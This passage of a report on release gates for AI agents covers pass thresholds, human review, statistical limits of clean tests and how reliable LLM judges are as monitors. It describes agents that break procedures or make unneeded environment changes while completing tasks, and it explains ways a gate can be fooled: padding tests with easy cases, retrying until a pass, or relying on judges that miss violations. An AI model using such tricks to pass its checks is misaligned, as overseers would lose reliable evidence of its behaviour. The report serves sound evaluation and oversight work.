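|---|---|---|
| Release | 22.2% | 76.2% |
| Review | 41.6% | 21.1% |
| Block | 36.2% | 2.7% |

Releasing the versions that the gate sent to review would have let through 64% of the worse versions, while blocking them would have stopped 24% of the unchanged ones. Human review can avoid both errors if the reviewers can tell the worse versions from the unchanged ones.

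### Two designs in use

Monte Carlo's agent investigates why a customer's data has gone wrong, such as why a table wasn't updated on time. When an engineer changes the agent, LLM judges score each test's results from 0 to 1. A score below 0.5 is a hard failure and stops the change, while a score above 0.8 is a pass. Peltinovich and colleagues call anything in between a soft failure.

A single soft failure doesn't normally stop the change, but several do. The run becomes a hard failure if at least 33% of the tests are soft failures or if there are more than two in total. This allows two soft failures in a run of seven or more tests, one in a run of four to six, and none in a run of three or fewer. The rule catches a version that has become slightly worse at everything, which a gate that blocked only scores below 0.5 would release.

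The fixed limit of two soft failures becomes harder to meet as the test suite grows. If each test of a sound version had an independent 10% chance of a mistaken soft failure, a suite of 10 tests would block about 7% of sound versions and a suite of 30 would block about 59%. Monte Carlo reruns the tests after such a block, which lowers these figures, but a larger suite would still need a higher limit.

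Peltinovich and colleagues don't mention anyone reviewing a soft failure before the change goes in, so their middle band works as a tolerance. A team that wants a review has to add that step. The documentation for Argo Rollouts, a tool for releasing software in stages, includes an example of one. A success rate of at least 90% passes, and one below 50% fails. A rate in between is inconclusive, and the tool pauses the release so that a person can decide whether to continue.

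Fetch's guide covers agents that are already live. If a safety score falls below its floor, the plan is to cut the affected agent's traffic to zero automatically and page the on-call engineer. If a quality score falls below its floor, staff receive an alert and triage the problem within 24 hours. Staff log both kinds of breach to look for trends.

The automatic cut did not exist when Fetch Rewards wrote the guide, because it depended on a component that engineers had yet to build. An operator had to cut the traffic by hand after the alert, and the agent would keep serving customers until then.

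Fetch prefers cutting traffic to rolling back the software because staff can easily reverse the cut if the judge was wrong. In the cost model, an easily reversed block has a low D. If blocking a good version costs no more than reviewing it, review is never the cheapest choice, however likely the version is to be bad. In that case, it makes sense to block first and have a person investigate while the agent is off. The 24-hour wait for quality breaches is reasonable only if a day of poor answers does little damage.

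### What a review has to specify

Sending a version to "manual review" achieves little if nobody knows whose job it is. The team should name the person who decides, and a deputy, before the test runs. That person should not be trying to ship the version. If a single check can settle a decision, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends adding a second one that the people improving the agent don't control. It suggests, for example, having someone who doesn't ship the agent approve changes to a threshold. The same separation makes sense for approving a breach, since that is in effect a one-time change to the threshold.

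The reviewer also needs evidence the gate didn't use. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a second check should cover failures the first can't detect, and presenting the same evidence in a different format adds little. A reviewer who receives only a page of scores will probably repeat the gate's result or guess. A reviewer of the refund agent should see the transcripts of the failed cases, the resulting order records and the old version's answers to the same customers. The judge's explanations are useful too, and Monte Carlo now asks for one with every score.

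Those explanations could also influence her before she has formed a view. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) has two people label each item independently, without knowing what the gate decided, and brings in a third to resolve ties. Doing this for every release would take a lot of reviewers' time. A less demanding option is to mix some passed answers with the failed ones and hide the judge's scores until the reviewer has recorded her own.

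The team needs a deadline because waiting adds to the cost of a review. In the earlier example, review is never the cheapest choice if it costs more than (1 − m)DH/(H + D), or about $15,700. Suppose the staff time costs $1,000 and each day of delay costs $2,000. A two-day review then costs the $5,000 assumed above, but one that takes more than about seven days is not worth doing. A team that releases every week would need a much shorter deadline.

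Besides approving or rejecting the version, the reviewer should be able to ask for more test runs when there are too few to be sure of the score, or release the version to only some customers. Red Hat's *Getting started with Argo Rollouts* includes an example that moves traffic to a new version in steps of 20 percentage points. If the harm is proportional to the number of customers, starting with 20% of them cuts a $1,000,000 harm to $200,000. A full review is then worth its cost only when the chance of a bad version is above about 3%, instead of 0.6%. A partial release doesn't help much if a single error could be catastrophic.

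Human review is worthwhile only if the reviewer's findings could stop the release. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* similarly argues that a medical test is worth doing only if the result may change the decision. If managers have already promised a customer the new version and will release it whatever the reviewer finds, the review wastes $5,000 and makes the release look safer than it is.

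A reviewer who approves a breach is granting a waiver, which needs a record. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* lists what to log for each gate decision: the metric values and thresholds, the decision, links to the evidence, the time and the identity of the person who signed. The record should also include the reviewer's reason, so that a later reviewer who faces the same drop in quality can see why a colleague accepted it and whether the reason still applies.

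The team also has to decide what happens if nobody answers. In Argo Rollouts, a pause with no set duration lasts until someone resumes the release. That is safe if the new version has no users yet. But if the pause comes after the step that sends 20% of traffic to the new version, customers in that 20% keep using it until the reviewer responds.

In the example, blocking a version costs less than releasing it if the chance that it is bad is above about 2%. On cost alone, most versions sent to review should therefore be blocked if nobody responds by the deadline, but those with a 0.6% to 2% chance of being bad should be released. Few teams can estimate the chance that precisely, and releasing unreviewed versions gives people a reason to ignore the request. It is better to keep the old version running when the deadline passes and send the decision to the deputy.

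## One standard for every agent, or thresholds set agent by agent

The refund team chose its thresholds to suit one agent. A company that runs 40 agents has to decide whether each team should set its own thresholds or all 40 agents should meet the same ones, such as a 95% pass rate on safety tests.

### The case for one standard

If 40 agents are each scored on five metrics, separate thresholds would mean 200 numbers, and someone has to be able to explain each one. A single standard has only five, so directors can quickly see which agents fall short, and an auditor can check every release against the same list.

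A single standard set by the company also stops teams from choosing their own thresholds, which matters because a team that wants to ship has a reason to pick one its agent already meets. It also gives new teams a threshold to work towards before they have any data of their own.

Some published guidance argues for consistency on similar grounds. GitLab's *AI Feature Quality Evaluation Framework*, a proposal for the company's own products, warns that without a consistent framework, engineers could waste time on features that don't meet users' needs. *Control 2.3*, an unofficial guide for financial firms, prefers consistent release gates to a separate approval process for each software platform, partly because consistent gates support the controls that US law requires of listed companies. GitLab's *How to govern agentic AI, MCPs, and AI code assistants* (2026) recommends a central catalogue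 in which administrators decide which agents to publish. These documents argue for a common procedure, which a company can adopt while still giving each agent its own pass rate.

### One fixed table in use

In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, Maiorano (2026) describes applying a single table of thresholds to a marketing assistant made up of eight specialised agents, which was in internal testing. Whenever developers merged new code, an automated gate ran a set of test questions and compared five metrics with the table. It promoted a version that met all five thresholds, rejected one that scored below 70% of any threshold, and held the rest for engineers to examine. Each metric was therefore soft between 70% and 100% of its threshold and hard below 70%.

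| Metric | Threshold | Automatic rejection | Results in 38 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | At least 80% | Below 56% | 91.5% to 100% |
| Context kept during a conversation | At least 90% | Below 63% | 100% every time |
| Response time, ignoring the slowest 5% | Under 15 seconds | Unclear | 8.0 to 14.6 seconds |
| Safety tests passed | At least 95% | Below 66.5% | 96% to 100% |
| Answers that cite a source when they need one | At least 80% | Below 56% | 50% to 100% |

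Over four weeks and more than 20 internal releases, the gate promoted 36 of the 38 runs and held none. It rejected the first two runs, in which the assistant cited a source in only half of the answers that needed one. No promoted version led to a rollback in later runs.

The study is good evidence that a fixed table can catch a badly broken version, but it provides little evidence on whether 95% is the right safety threshold. No run scored below 96%, so that threshold never affected a decision. When Maiorano removed the safety metric from the gate and replayed all 38 runs, the decisions were the same. The middle band is also untested because no version landed in it. That band is wide enough that a version that failed a third of its safety tests would have gone to engineers instead of being rejected.

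When Maiorano had an LLM judge read 40 answers that the gate's checks had accepted, the judge rejected nine of them, some for inventing product features.

Applying one rule to different kinds of metrics can also cause errors. The published pseudocode treats response time like the other four metrics, where lower is worse. Followed literally, it would reject a version for answering in under 10.5 seconds. The recorded decisions show that the real gate did not do this.

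Maiorano would change the table for other industries. A healthcare system would need a safety pass rate of at least 99%, a legal system would depend most on its citations and could take longer to reply, and a coding agent would need tests of whether its programs work. Only two of the 38 runs reached 99% on safety, so the gate would have held 34 of the 36 runs it promoted if it had used the healthcare threshold. The two that would still have passed had just 13 test questions each.

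### The same failure rate, different harm

At a 1% failure rate, an agent that handles 10,000 refunds a day makes 100 wrong payments a day, while an agent that writes 20 internal summaries a day produces one poor draft every five days. If a wrong payment costs $30 and a poor draft costs $5 in staff time to rewrite, the first agent's failures cost $3,000 a day and the second's cost $1. A shared limit of 1% therefore looks too lax for the refund agent, and tightening it enough for refunds would be pointless for summaries.

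The difference in severity matters, but the role of volume is less obvious. An agent that handles more refunds makes more mistakes but also does more useful work. If a correct refund is worth $10 to the company and a wrong one costs $30, the agent is worth running at any failure rate below 25%, whether it handles ten or 10,000 refunds a day.

Volume matters because the cost of making an agent more reliable is largely fixed. Suppose it takes $45,000 of engineering and testing to cut either agent's failure rate from 1% to 0.1%. The refund agent would make 90 fewer wrong payments a day, saving $2,700, so the work would pay for itself in 17 days. The same work on the summary agent would save 90 cents a day and take more than 130 years to pay for itself. If the company required a 0.1% failure rate from every agent, the summary team would either waste the money or give up a useful agent.

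A company may also be able to bear only a certain total loss. If the finance department accepts $300 a day in wrong payments, the refund agent can make ten a day, a failure rate of 0.1%.

### The same score, different quality

Scores also depend on how hard the tests are, so two agents that both score 80% against a common threshold may differ in quality. In Maiorano's study, the assistant completed at least 98.3% of its tasks in each of the first 11 runs, which used at most 59 questions. After the team expanded the test to 106 questions, including harder ones, the figure fell as low as 91.5%. Maiorano attributes the fall to the harder questions and not to a worse assistant, though only an experiment with a fixed set of questions could confirm that.

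If scores can shift like this for one assistant within four weeks, a given score is unlikely to mean the same thing for a coding agent as for a legal one. Code can check whether a program runs, but a legal answer may need an LLM judge, whose accuracy also varies between domains.

Because scores depend on the test cases, a common threshold does less to stop teams from being lenient if they can choose the cases. The new refund agent made unauthorised payments in six of 200 cases, a score of 97%. If the team added 400 easy cases in which every customer was clearly owed a refund, the agent would probably pass them all and score 594 out of 600, or 99%. A company that wants a common floor for unauthorised payments therefore has to control the test as well, for example by fixing the share of cases in which the agent should refuse.

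Amazon Web Services' *AGENTOPS06-BP02 Evaluate and track ongoing agent performance* lists using generic evaluation criteria for all agents as a common mistake, because the results don't reflect the value each agent delivers. It recommends weighting the criteria by use case. Satisfaction might count more than efficiency for a customer-support agent, while efficiency might count more than relevance for an agent that automates internal work.

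AWS also sells 13 ready-made evaluators that measure qualities such as correctness and whether the agent chose the right tool. A team can therefore use the same evaluators for different agents and set different thresholds for each, which preserves some of the comparability of a single standard. Whatever weights a team chooses, it still needs separate minimum scores.

### How to set a threshold for one agent

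A sensible place to start is what the agent may do without a person's consent. GitLab's guide to trial projects describes four levels of autonomy: an agent may recommend an action, prepare something without applying it, act after a person approves, or act alone within set boundaries. GitLab advises teams to test the level they might authorise, because an agent's recommendations show little about whether it can carry them out safely.

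GitLab's *意思決定に耐えるエージェント型AIパイロットの設計法*, the Japanese edition of the guide, also sorts actions into three tiers of risk and asks for different evidence in each.

| Risk | Example | What GitLab asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Explaining why a software build failed | Measures of usefulness and accuracy, with a person checking the answer |
| Medium | Preparing a code change | Passing tests, a limited scope and a reviewer's approval |
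| High | Merging or deploying a change | Strict authorisation, mandatory controls, a way to undo the change and a much higher reliability threshold |

One agent could do all three, so it may make sense to set a threshold for each action rather than for the whole agent. The refund agent also does low-risk work, such as telling customers where their parcels are, and the team has no reason to hold those answers to the standard it sets for payments. GitLab treats required controls, such as approval rules, separately as hard gates.

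Reversibility also matters. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* lets an agent take low-risk, reversible actions on its own, but requires it to notify an operator of medium-risk actions and get explicit approval for high-risk or irreversible ones.

For harms that have a reasonable price, a team can turn these considerations into a number. Let N be the number of tasks a day, h the cost of a failure, s the share of failures that a person stops in time, r the share of the remaining harm that staff can later undo, and L the daily loss that the company will accept. The highest acceptable failure rate is then

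f = L / (N × h × (1 − s) × (1 − r)).

For the refund agent, with a limit of $300 a day and no safeguards, f is 300/300,000, or 0.1%. If a person approves each payment and catches half of the wrong ones, f doubles to 0.2%. If the company also recovers 80% of the money that still goes out wrongly, f rises to 1%. With both safeguards, the same agent can reasonably have a threshold ten times looser, provided the team has measured how well they work.

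The company can also limit h directly. Mondaq's *Contracting For Effective Agentic AI Pilots* suggests writing limits on an agent's authority into the trial contract. A purchasing agent might draft orders below a set amount but need a person's authorisation to send them. The contract should also specify which failures the supplier may fix and retest, and which ones pause or end the trial. A limit on each transaction does not cap the total, so an agent that makes thousands of small payments also needs a daily limit.

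For the summary agent, the formula gives 300%, so even a 100% failure rate would cost less than $300 a day. A team still wouldn't want an agent whose drafts are mostly useless, so it has to set the threshold another way. GitLab's *AI Evaluation Guidelines* generally base thresholds on what users expect, such as at least 85% of explanations being technically correct and 95% of responses arriving within three seconds. According to the guidelines, a team may have to wait for users' feedback before it can set a threshold for a new kind of metric. Until then, the team could keep the metric on observe, as AGO allows.

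Expectations also depend on who the users are. Staff may accept an early version that customers would not. OpenAI sets a higher standard for public release than for internal use.

Finally, the team needs a test large enough to support the threshold. GitLab points out that an agent that succeeds in 20 out of 20 attempts could still have a true failure rate of almost 14%, at 95% confidence. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, a team needs 299 cases without a failure, and to show that it is below 0.1%, 2,995. The refund agent handles that many customers in under eight hours, but the summary agent would take 150 days to write as many drafts. Under a company-wide threshold of 99.9%, small teams would therefore need evidence that they could hardly collect. GitLab advises teams to plan enough runs for a threshold that matters or to admit that the trial can't support the claim.

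### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act points towards separate thresholds for each system it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Article 9(8) requires providers to test these systems before they go on the market or into service, using metrics and probabilistic thresholds that are defined beforehand and appropriate to the system's intended purpose. Recital 74, in the Act's preamble, likewise ties the appropriate level of accuracy to the intended purpose.

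Article 9(8) of the EU AI Act sets no numerical thresholds. A company could use one threshold for several high-risk systems, but it would have to justify that threshold for each of them, which removes much of the convenience. An ordinary retailer's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk, so the article would not apply to it.

The rule is also not yet binding. The Digital Omnibus, which amends the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products such as machinery.

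### Common floors with local thresholds

A company can combine the two approaches. A central office sets a few minimum standards for every agent, and each team proposes thresholds for its own metrics, which the office must approve before any test runs. Teams may set stricter standards than these minimums, but not looser ones.

The best candidates for common floors are rules that mean the same thing for every agent. No agent should reveal passwords or act outside its permissions, and no gate should count a missing result as a pass. AGO's fixed list of critical findings already works like this.

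The US Department of War follows a similar pattern for software. GitLab's *The Pentagon wants to know who checks code when AI writes it* describes an instruction, in effect since 8 September 2026, that covers every acquisition programme with software, whatever its cost. Developers must review and test AI-written code to the same standard as human-written code. A person must also approve any change to a function critical to security or safety.

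A common pass rate is much less useful as a floor. Every agent has to meet it, so the office must set it low enough for the least risky agent to meet at a reasonable cost. If that rate is 95%, the refund agent could make 500 wrong payments a day and still meet the floor. Its customers and owner therefore depend for protection on the agent's local threshold and on the people who set and approve it.

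The office also has to keep its own workload manageable. Forty agents with weekly releases produce 2,080 releases a year, and AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows* warns that requiring a person to sign off every change creates bottlenecks and encourages teams to bypass the process. AWS sorts changes into three tiers instead:

- Minor changes to wording or logging need only automated checks.
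- New tool connections and restructured instructions also need a colleague's review.
- New models, greater autonomy and changes to safeguards need approval from several people, including the technical lead and the business owner.

In every tier, the automated checks run first, and a change that fails them never reaches a human reviewer for approval. All the automated thresholds in this design are therefore hard.

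The central office can approve an agent's thresholds and test cases when the team first registers the agent, and again whenever either changes, instead of approving each release. A request to loosen a threshold should count as a change to a safeguard and go through the strictest tier of review.

### When teams rate their own agents

This compromise depends on putting each agent in the right tier. The team that built an agent knows the most about it but also gains from a low risk rating, which brings looser thresholds and fewer approvals. Under AWS's scheme, a change the team rates as low-risk needs no human approval.

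AWS reserves its lowest tier for edits that can't materially alter an agent's behaviour, and gives minor wording changes to the agent's instructions as an example. But teams need tests to find out whether an edit alters behaviour, and Peltinovich and colleagues traced some of their agent's failures to rewritten prompts. The automated checks still run in this tier, so an edit wrongly placed there skips human review but must still pass those checks.

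Some organisations let people rate the risk of their own work. GitLab's *AI Section Product Development Flow* has the person responsible for an irreversible product decision choose its risk tier, and the lower tier gets a 48-hour review. The EU AI Act also lets providers make the first judgement. A system used in a listed high-risk area can avoid high-risk status if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task (*CHAPTER III*, law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the high-risk rules). An agent that prepares notes on loan applicants might count as a clerical aid or as an influence on who gets a loan. Its provider would much prefer to classify it as a clerical aid, which could keep it out of the high-risk category.

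One remedy is to base the rating on facts that another person can check. The central office can ask whether the agent can move money, how much it can move in a day, whether anyone can reverse its actions and whether it acts without approval, instead of asking the team how risky the agent is. AWS similarly advises companies to define the criteria for each tier so that everyone classifies changes consistently.

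It is even better to make the rating control what the agent can do. AWS recommends writing the tiers into access policies, which a gateway enforces before the agent acts. If the refund team registers its agent as low-risk, the gateway stops the agent from paying refunds. The team has to ask for a higher tier to get the permissions it needs, so it gains little from a low rating.

An agent's access policies don't reveal the harm that can come from how people use its output. An agent that summarises patients' records before surgery may need only permission to read them, yet a summary that leaves out bleomycin could contribute to a death. The office therefore also has to find out who relies on the output and for what decisions. It should ask those people, because the team may not know.

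Ratings also go out of date. The summary agent could grow from 20 drafts a day to 2,000, or loan officers could start using its drafts to decide applications, without anyone changing the agent. AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP03 Augment change management to accommodate technical improvements and business requirements* suggests tracking figures such as the number of changes and the time approvals take, to check that the tiers still fit. Those figures are better for finding slow approvals than for finding wrong ratings. To check the ratings, the office could inspect a random sample of low-risk agents each quarter, with the power to move an agent up a tier and suspend its releases until the team meets the stricter thresholds.

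## Whether the scores are reliable enough to block on

Suppose the refund team fixes its new version, reruns the 200 cases and finds no unauthorised refunds. That result meets even a 100% floor. But the agent handles 10,000 refunds a day, so the team needs to know how much it can infer from 200 clean cases about the next 10,000.

### What a clean test proves

If an agent fails a fraction p of the time, it gets through n independent runs without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

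p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If the true rate were above that limit, more than 95% of tests this size would show at least one failure.

| Clean runs | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Chance that an agent with a 1% failure rate gets through clean |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 82% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 37% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 13% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 5% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | Almost none |

The refund team's clean test therefore doesn't rule out a rate of 1.4%, or 140 wrong payments a day.

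A gate can enforce "no violation in the test" with any number of cases, because it only has to count violations. Requiring the test to show that the true rate is below 1% takes at least 299 cases, so an agent with no violations in 200 cases would still fail. The team should therefore report "no unauthorised refunds in 200 cases" and not claim a rate below 1%.

The six unauthorised refunds in the earlier test were much stronger evidence. The same kind of calculation puts the true rate above about 1.3% with 95% confidence, so the team could be fairly sure the version exceeded a 1% limit.

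A single violation is harder to interpret. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) describes an exam for robot skills, such as stacking bowls, that requires at least 95 successes in 100 attempts and no safety aborts. Twelve candidates reached 95 successes, but five of them failed only because of the abort rule, two for a single abort. The researchers then tested the four candidates closest to the bar on 300 new layouts. The results supported two of the verdicts and suggested that one skill had failed through bad luck. The fourth fell in a range where a zero-abort rule can't reliably separate good skills from bad.

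A larger test that allows a few failures is less likely to block a sound version. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of a 1% limit, has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 299 cases. A test of 628 cases that allows up to two failures supports the same 1% limit, and that agent would fail it only about 3% of the time.

Teams can save some test runs by stopping early. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on certifying trained control software, suggests adding runs only while the early results leave a pass within reach. Failing a version early can't let a bad one through, but adding cases after a failed test until the score recovers can, because it gives a bad version extra chances to pass.

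Ordinary tests are too small for very rare harms, since showing that a rate is below one in a million would take about three million clean runs. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, recommends tests that separate safe systems from unsafe ones more sharply. Suppose testers who try to provoke the harm succeed in 90% of campaigns against an unsafe agent and 10% against a safe one. If one campaign fails to provoke the harm, the odds that the agent is unsafe fall to a ninth of what they were. An ordinary test would need about 4,400 clean prompts to give equally strong evidence that the harm rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. Kaur's percentages are illustrative, so a team would have to measure its testers' success on agents it already knows to be safe or unsafe.

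### When 200 runs are fewer than 200 tests

The formula assumes that the runs are independent. If the refund team ran 40 cases five times each, it would have 200 runs. But if the agent did the same thing in all five runs of each case, the team would have only 40 independent tests, and the upper limit would be 7.2% instead of 1.5%.

Published safety results often have this problem. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines zero or near-zero results that AI developers have reported. The OpenAI result covers repeated attempts at one task, and the Anthropic result counts tasks that the model could attempt up to 30 times, so neither count can go directly into the formula. A 0% reported without the number of runs is even less informative because it could be rounded.

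The formula also assumes that the cases represent the requests the agent will receive. The cases in the refund team's rerun are less representative because the developers had already seen the six failures and fixed them. They may have fixed the general fault or only those six situations, and rerunning the old cases can't show which. The team needs new cases, including some where the customer is just outside the refund period or claims that a manager promised an exception.

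### How false alarms add up

If ten independent hard metrics each fail a sound version 5% of the time, the gate blocks 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%, of sound versions. To keep the total at 5%, the team would have to hold each metric's false-failure rate to about 0.5%.

False alarms can also accumulate within one metric. Under AGO's rule, one blocked case blocks the whole version, so a check on 200 cases has 200 chances to raise a false alarm. If an LLM judge wrongly flags 1% of good answers, the gate will block 87% of flawless versions. To keep that figure at 5%, the judge could wrongly flag no more than one good answer in 3,900.

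A program that compares the payment log with the refund policy can plausibly be that accurate. To show that a judge is equally accurate, a team would need to test it on almost 12,000 good answers without one false flag, and none of the judge studies below comes near that number.

### What a retry can hide

About one in ten of Monte Carlo's tests gives a spurious result, so Peltinovich and colleagues rerun tests automatically when soft failures add up to a block. If the second run passes, they treat the failure as random.

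Retrying a failed score makes sense if the retry repeats only the judge's assessment of the same output. If the judge wrongly fails 10% of good answers and its errors are independent, only 1% of good answers will fail twice. However, the retry also lets more bad answers pass. Under the same assumption, a judge that catches 80% of bad answers on one try will fail only 64% of them both times.

Scoring every output three times and taking the majority avoids this bias. With the same error rates, the share of good answers wrongly failed falls from 10% to about 3%, and the share of bad answers caught rises from 80% to 90%. Repeated scoring doesn't help when the judge makes the same mistake every time, for example because it misreads the policy.

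Rerunning the agent is much riskier. An agent that fails a check 30% of the time has a 91% chance of passing if the gate allows one retry (1 − 0.3²) and a 97% chance if it allows two. A team that reruns the agent should count every attempt in the score, because customers can't discard a failed first attempt.

Peltinovich and colleagues don't specify whether their retries repeat the agent's work or only the judge's. They do run tests several times and revise or remove those whose scores vary too much. This is a good way to find faulty tests, but the team should first check that the variation comes from the judge. Otherwise, it could remove a test whose scores vary because the agent is unreliable.

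### How well AGO's judges performed

Zeloni and colleagues tested two LLM judges on RAGBench, a public collection of questions, source documents and answers. Both judges scored the same 1,200 answers, 100 from each of RAGBench's 12 datasets, on how well they stuck to their source documents. The reference labels came from other language models calibrated against human labels, so they contain some errors.

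One of the two measures, AUROC, is the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen supported answer higher than a randomly chosen unsupported one. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect judge would get 1. The cheap judge, GPT-4.1 nano, got 0.603, and GPT-4o got 0.783.

AUROC measures only how well a judge ranks answers, but a gate has to pass or fail them at a threshold. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) measures how closely those decisions match the labels. If TP and TN are the numbers of correct positive and negative decisions, and FP and FN the numbers of incorrect ones, then

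MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for decisions unrelated to the labels. At AGO's threshold of 0.8, GPT-4o's MCC ranged from 0.040 on one dataset to 0.618 on another. A gate that relied on GPT-4o would have been nearly useless on the first dataset and moderately informative on the second.

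Sometimes a low MCC is due to the threshold. On the delucionqa dataset, GPT-4o had an MCC of only 0.166 but an AUROC of 0.800. It ranked the answers well, so a different threshold would probably have worked better. On emanual, its MCC was 0.040 and its AUROC was only 0.630, so changing the threshold would help less. Zeloni and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9 for the cheap judge and never got an MCC above 0.17.

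Only the comparison with labels on the full sample showed how weak the cheap judge was. Its output did not reveal this, because every response was in the correct format and the explanations were plausible. A pilot with 300 examples was inconclusive, with a 95% interval for AUROC of 0.495 to 0.631.

### Newer judges on agents' work

Both of AGO's judges are old models, and they assessed written answers rather than agents' actions. In studies from 2026, newer judges are more accurate on some questions, but their accuracy still varies by a similar amount from question to question.

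In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had three people label each of 200 runs by coding agents and compared the majority view with three judges. One of the judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5, agreed with the majority 98% of the time on whether the agent had made unnecessary changes to its computing environment, but only 68.5% of the time on whether the agent had done what the user asked. Do and colleagues attribute the difference to having to follow every action through a long log and work out the combined result.

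Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OSWorld-Pro*, found a similar split when GPT-5.6 Sol judged agents that operate a computer through its screen. They used macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to the yes and no labels and penalises both misses and false flags. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94.3 on whether the agent had completed a step of its task, compared with 97.6 for a second human. It scored 61.9 on whether the step was possible, compared with 91.6 for the second human. Human annotators marked 15.3% of cases as impossible, but the judge marked only 5.1%, and it became worse at spotting these cases when it reasoned more.

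A judge's reliability can also change with the setting. *JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security* (Wang and Gao, 2026) tested five judges on 5,219 records of agents' actions from four collections. With the same threshold, GLM-5.2 caught 88% of the unsafe records in one collection but 31% in another, where the danger was data passing between services that should have stayed separate. DeepSeek-V4-Pro returned a usable verdict for only 59% of the records. Its 98.7% accuracy on one collection covers just 151 of 500 records, which is a good reason for AGO's rule that a missing result doesn't count as a pass.

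Adding more judges doesn't necessarily make the scores more reliable. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compared six judges with a program that scored agents' tool calls against a known correct sequence. When the judges couldn't see that sequence, their agreement with the program on hard requests was about 77% to 82%. Combining all six gave 79.5%, no better than the best single judge at 79.8%, because they tended to make the same mistakes.

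Clegg and colleagues propose calling in a person when evaluators disagree. Disagreement is a good reason to call a reviewer, but agreement is poor evidence that the judges are right. When Verma and colleagues' judges didn't have the correct sequence, pairs of them gave identical scores 92.6% of the time, so many of their errors would not have triggered a review.

In the most encouraging result, from *SkillForgeBench* (2026), a judge agreed with a person on 96% of 941 decisions about runs by Claude Opus 4.8. The judge applied specific written criteria to both the process and the result of each run. Two runs of the judge disagreed with each other about as often as either disagreed with the person, so a majority vote over several judge runs might remove some of the remaining errors.

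### Why a high agreement rate can mislead

If 95% of answers are good, a judge that passes everything will agree with people 95% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is (a − e)/(1 − e), where a is the observed agreement and e is the agreement expected by chance.

*AgentLTL* (2026) compares a judge with a program that checks whether an agent's claims are grounded in its tool results. The two agreed on 77.6% of 1,917 records. But the program accepted 20.9% of the answers and the judge 6.4%, so they would have agreed on about 75.4% by chance, and kappa was only 0.09. The judge in *SkillForgeBench* had a kappa of about 0.90, so chance doesn't explain its 96% agreement.

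For a hard metric, the team also needs to know how many of the judge's flags are correct. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) tested a judge on 855 pairs of agent outputs. The judge caught 61 of 62 confidentiality violations but also raised 95 false flags, so only 39% of its flags were correct. Although it wrongly flagged only 12% of the harmless cases, those cases far outnumbered the violations. Such a judge is useful for finding cases that a person should read, but if it blocked releases automatically, it would do so mostly for violations that never happened.

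### What AGO requires before a judge can block

AGO starts every judge metric in review mode. Zeloni and colleagues set these conditions for validating the judge against human labels:

- The set must contain at least 30 cases for a basic check and at least 100 for one that supports release decisions.
- At least 30% of the cases must belong to the rarer class, usually the failures, and some must be borderline.
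- Two people label each case independently and then resolve their differences. Their initial agreement indicates the best that anyone can expect from the judge.
- The metric may move to block mode only if the lower end of the confidence interval for the judge's agreement is high enough and the interval is narrow enough.

The approval covers one model, one set of instructions and one threshold. If the team or the model's supplier changes any of them, the team must validate the judge again.

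This is a sensible rule, but 100 cases are too few for a metric on which one failure blocks the release. Suppose the judge correctly labels all 100 cases, of which 30 are bad and 70 are good. By the formula for clean runs, it could still miss up to 9.5% of bad answers and wrongly flag up to 4.2% of good ones. At a 4.2% false-flag rate, a flawless version would receive about eight false flags in a test of 200 cases. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) has the same limitation. People reviewed 25 of a judge's apparent false alarms and found that none were actually false alarms, but the true share could still be about 12%.

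A team can correct a failure rate for the judge's known errors. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) does this with two figures from a small human-labelled set, the share t of bad answers that the judge flags and the share f of good answers that it flags by mistake. If the true failure rate is R, the judge will flag

tR + f(1 − R)

of all answers. The method also allows for uncertainty in t and f.

The correction works well for common failures but not for rare ones. Suppose a judge flags 90% of bad answers and 5% of good ones. In 200 cases, a perfect agent would get 10 flags on average and an agent with a 1% failure rate would get 11.7, which is too small a difference to tell them apart. To show that a perfect agent is below the 1% limit, with the usual 95% confidence and an 80% chance of success, the team would need roughly 4,500 cases even if it knew the judge's error rates exactly.

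*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) lets the judge decline uncertain cases. It uses human-labelled examples to set how certain the judge must be to keep its error rate below a chosen limit on the cases it does judge. A release gate could send the declined cases to a person. The guarantee holds only if new cases resemble the labelled ones, and a very low error limit might leave most cases for people to assess.

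### When the score measures the wrong thing

Even a precise score can mislead if the test counts the wrong thing as success. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) checked whether agents had broken procedures in simulated customer-service tasks they completed. In the retail tasks, GPT-5's success rate fell from 79% to 58% once runs with violations no longer counted as successes. A Mistral model fell from 68% to 16% and Kimi K2 from 61% to 27%, which reversed their order. The exact figures are uncertain because an LLM judge found many of the violations, and it was right in 89.3% of 150 spot checks. But that error rate is unlikely to explain such large falls.

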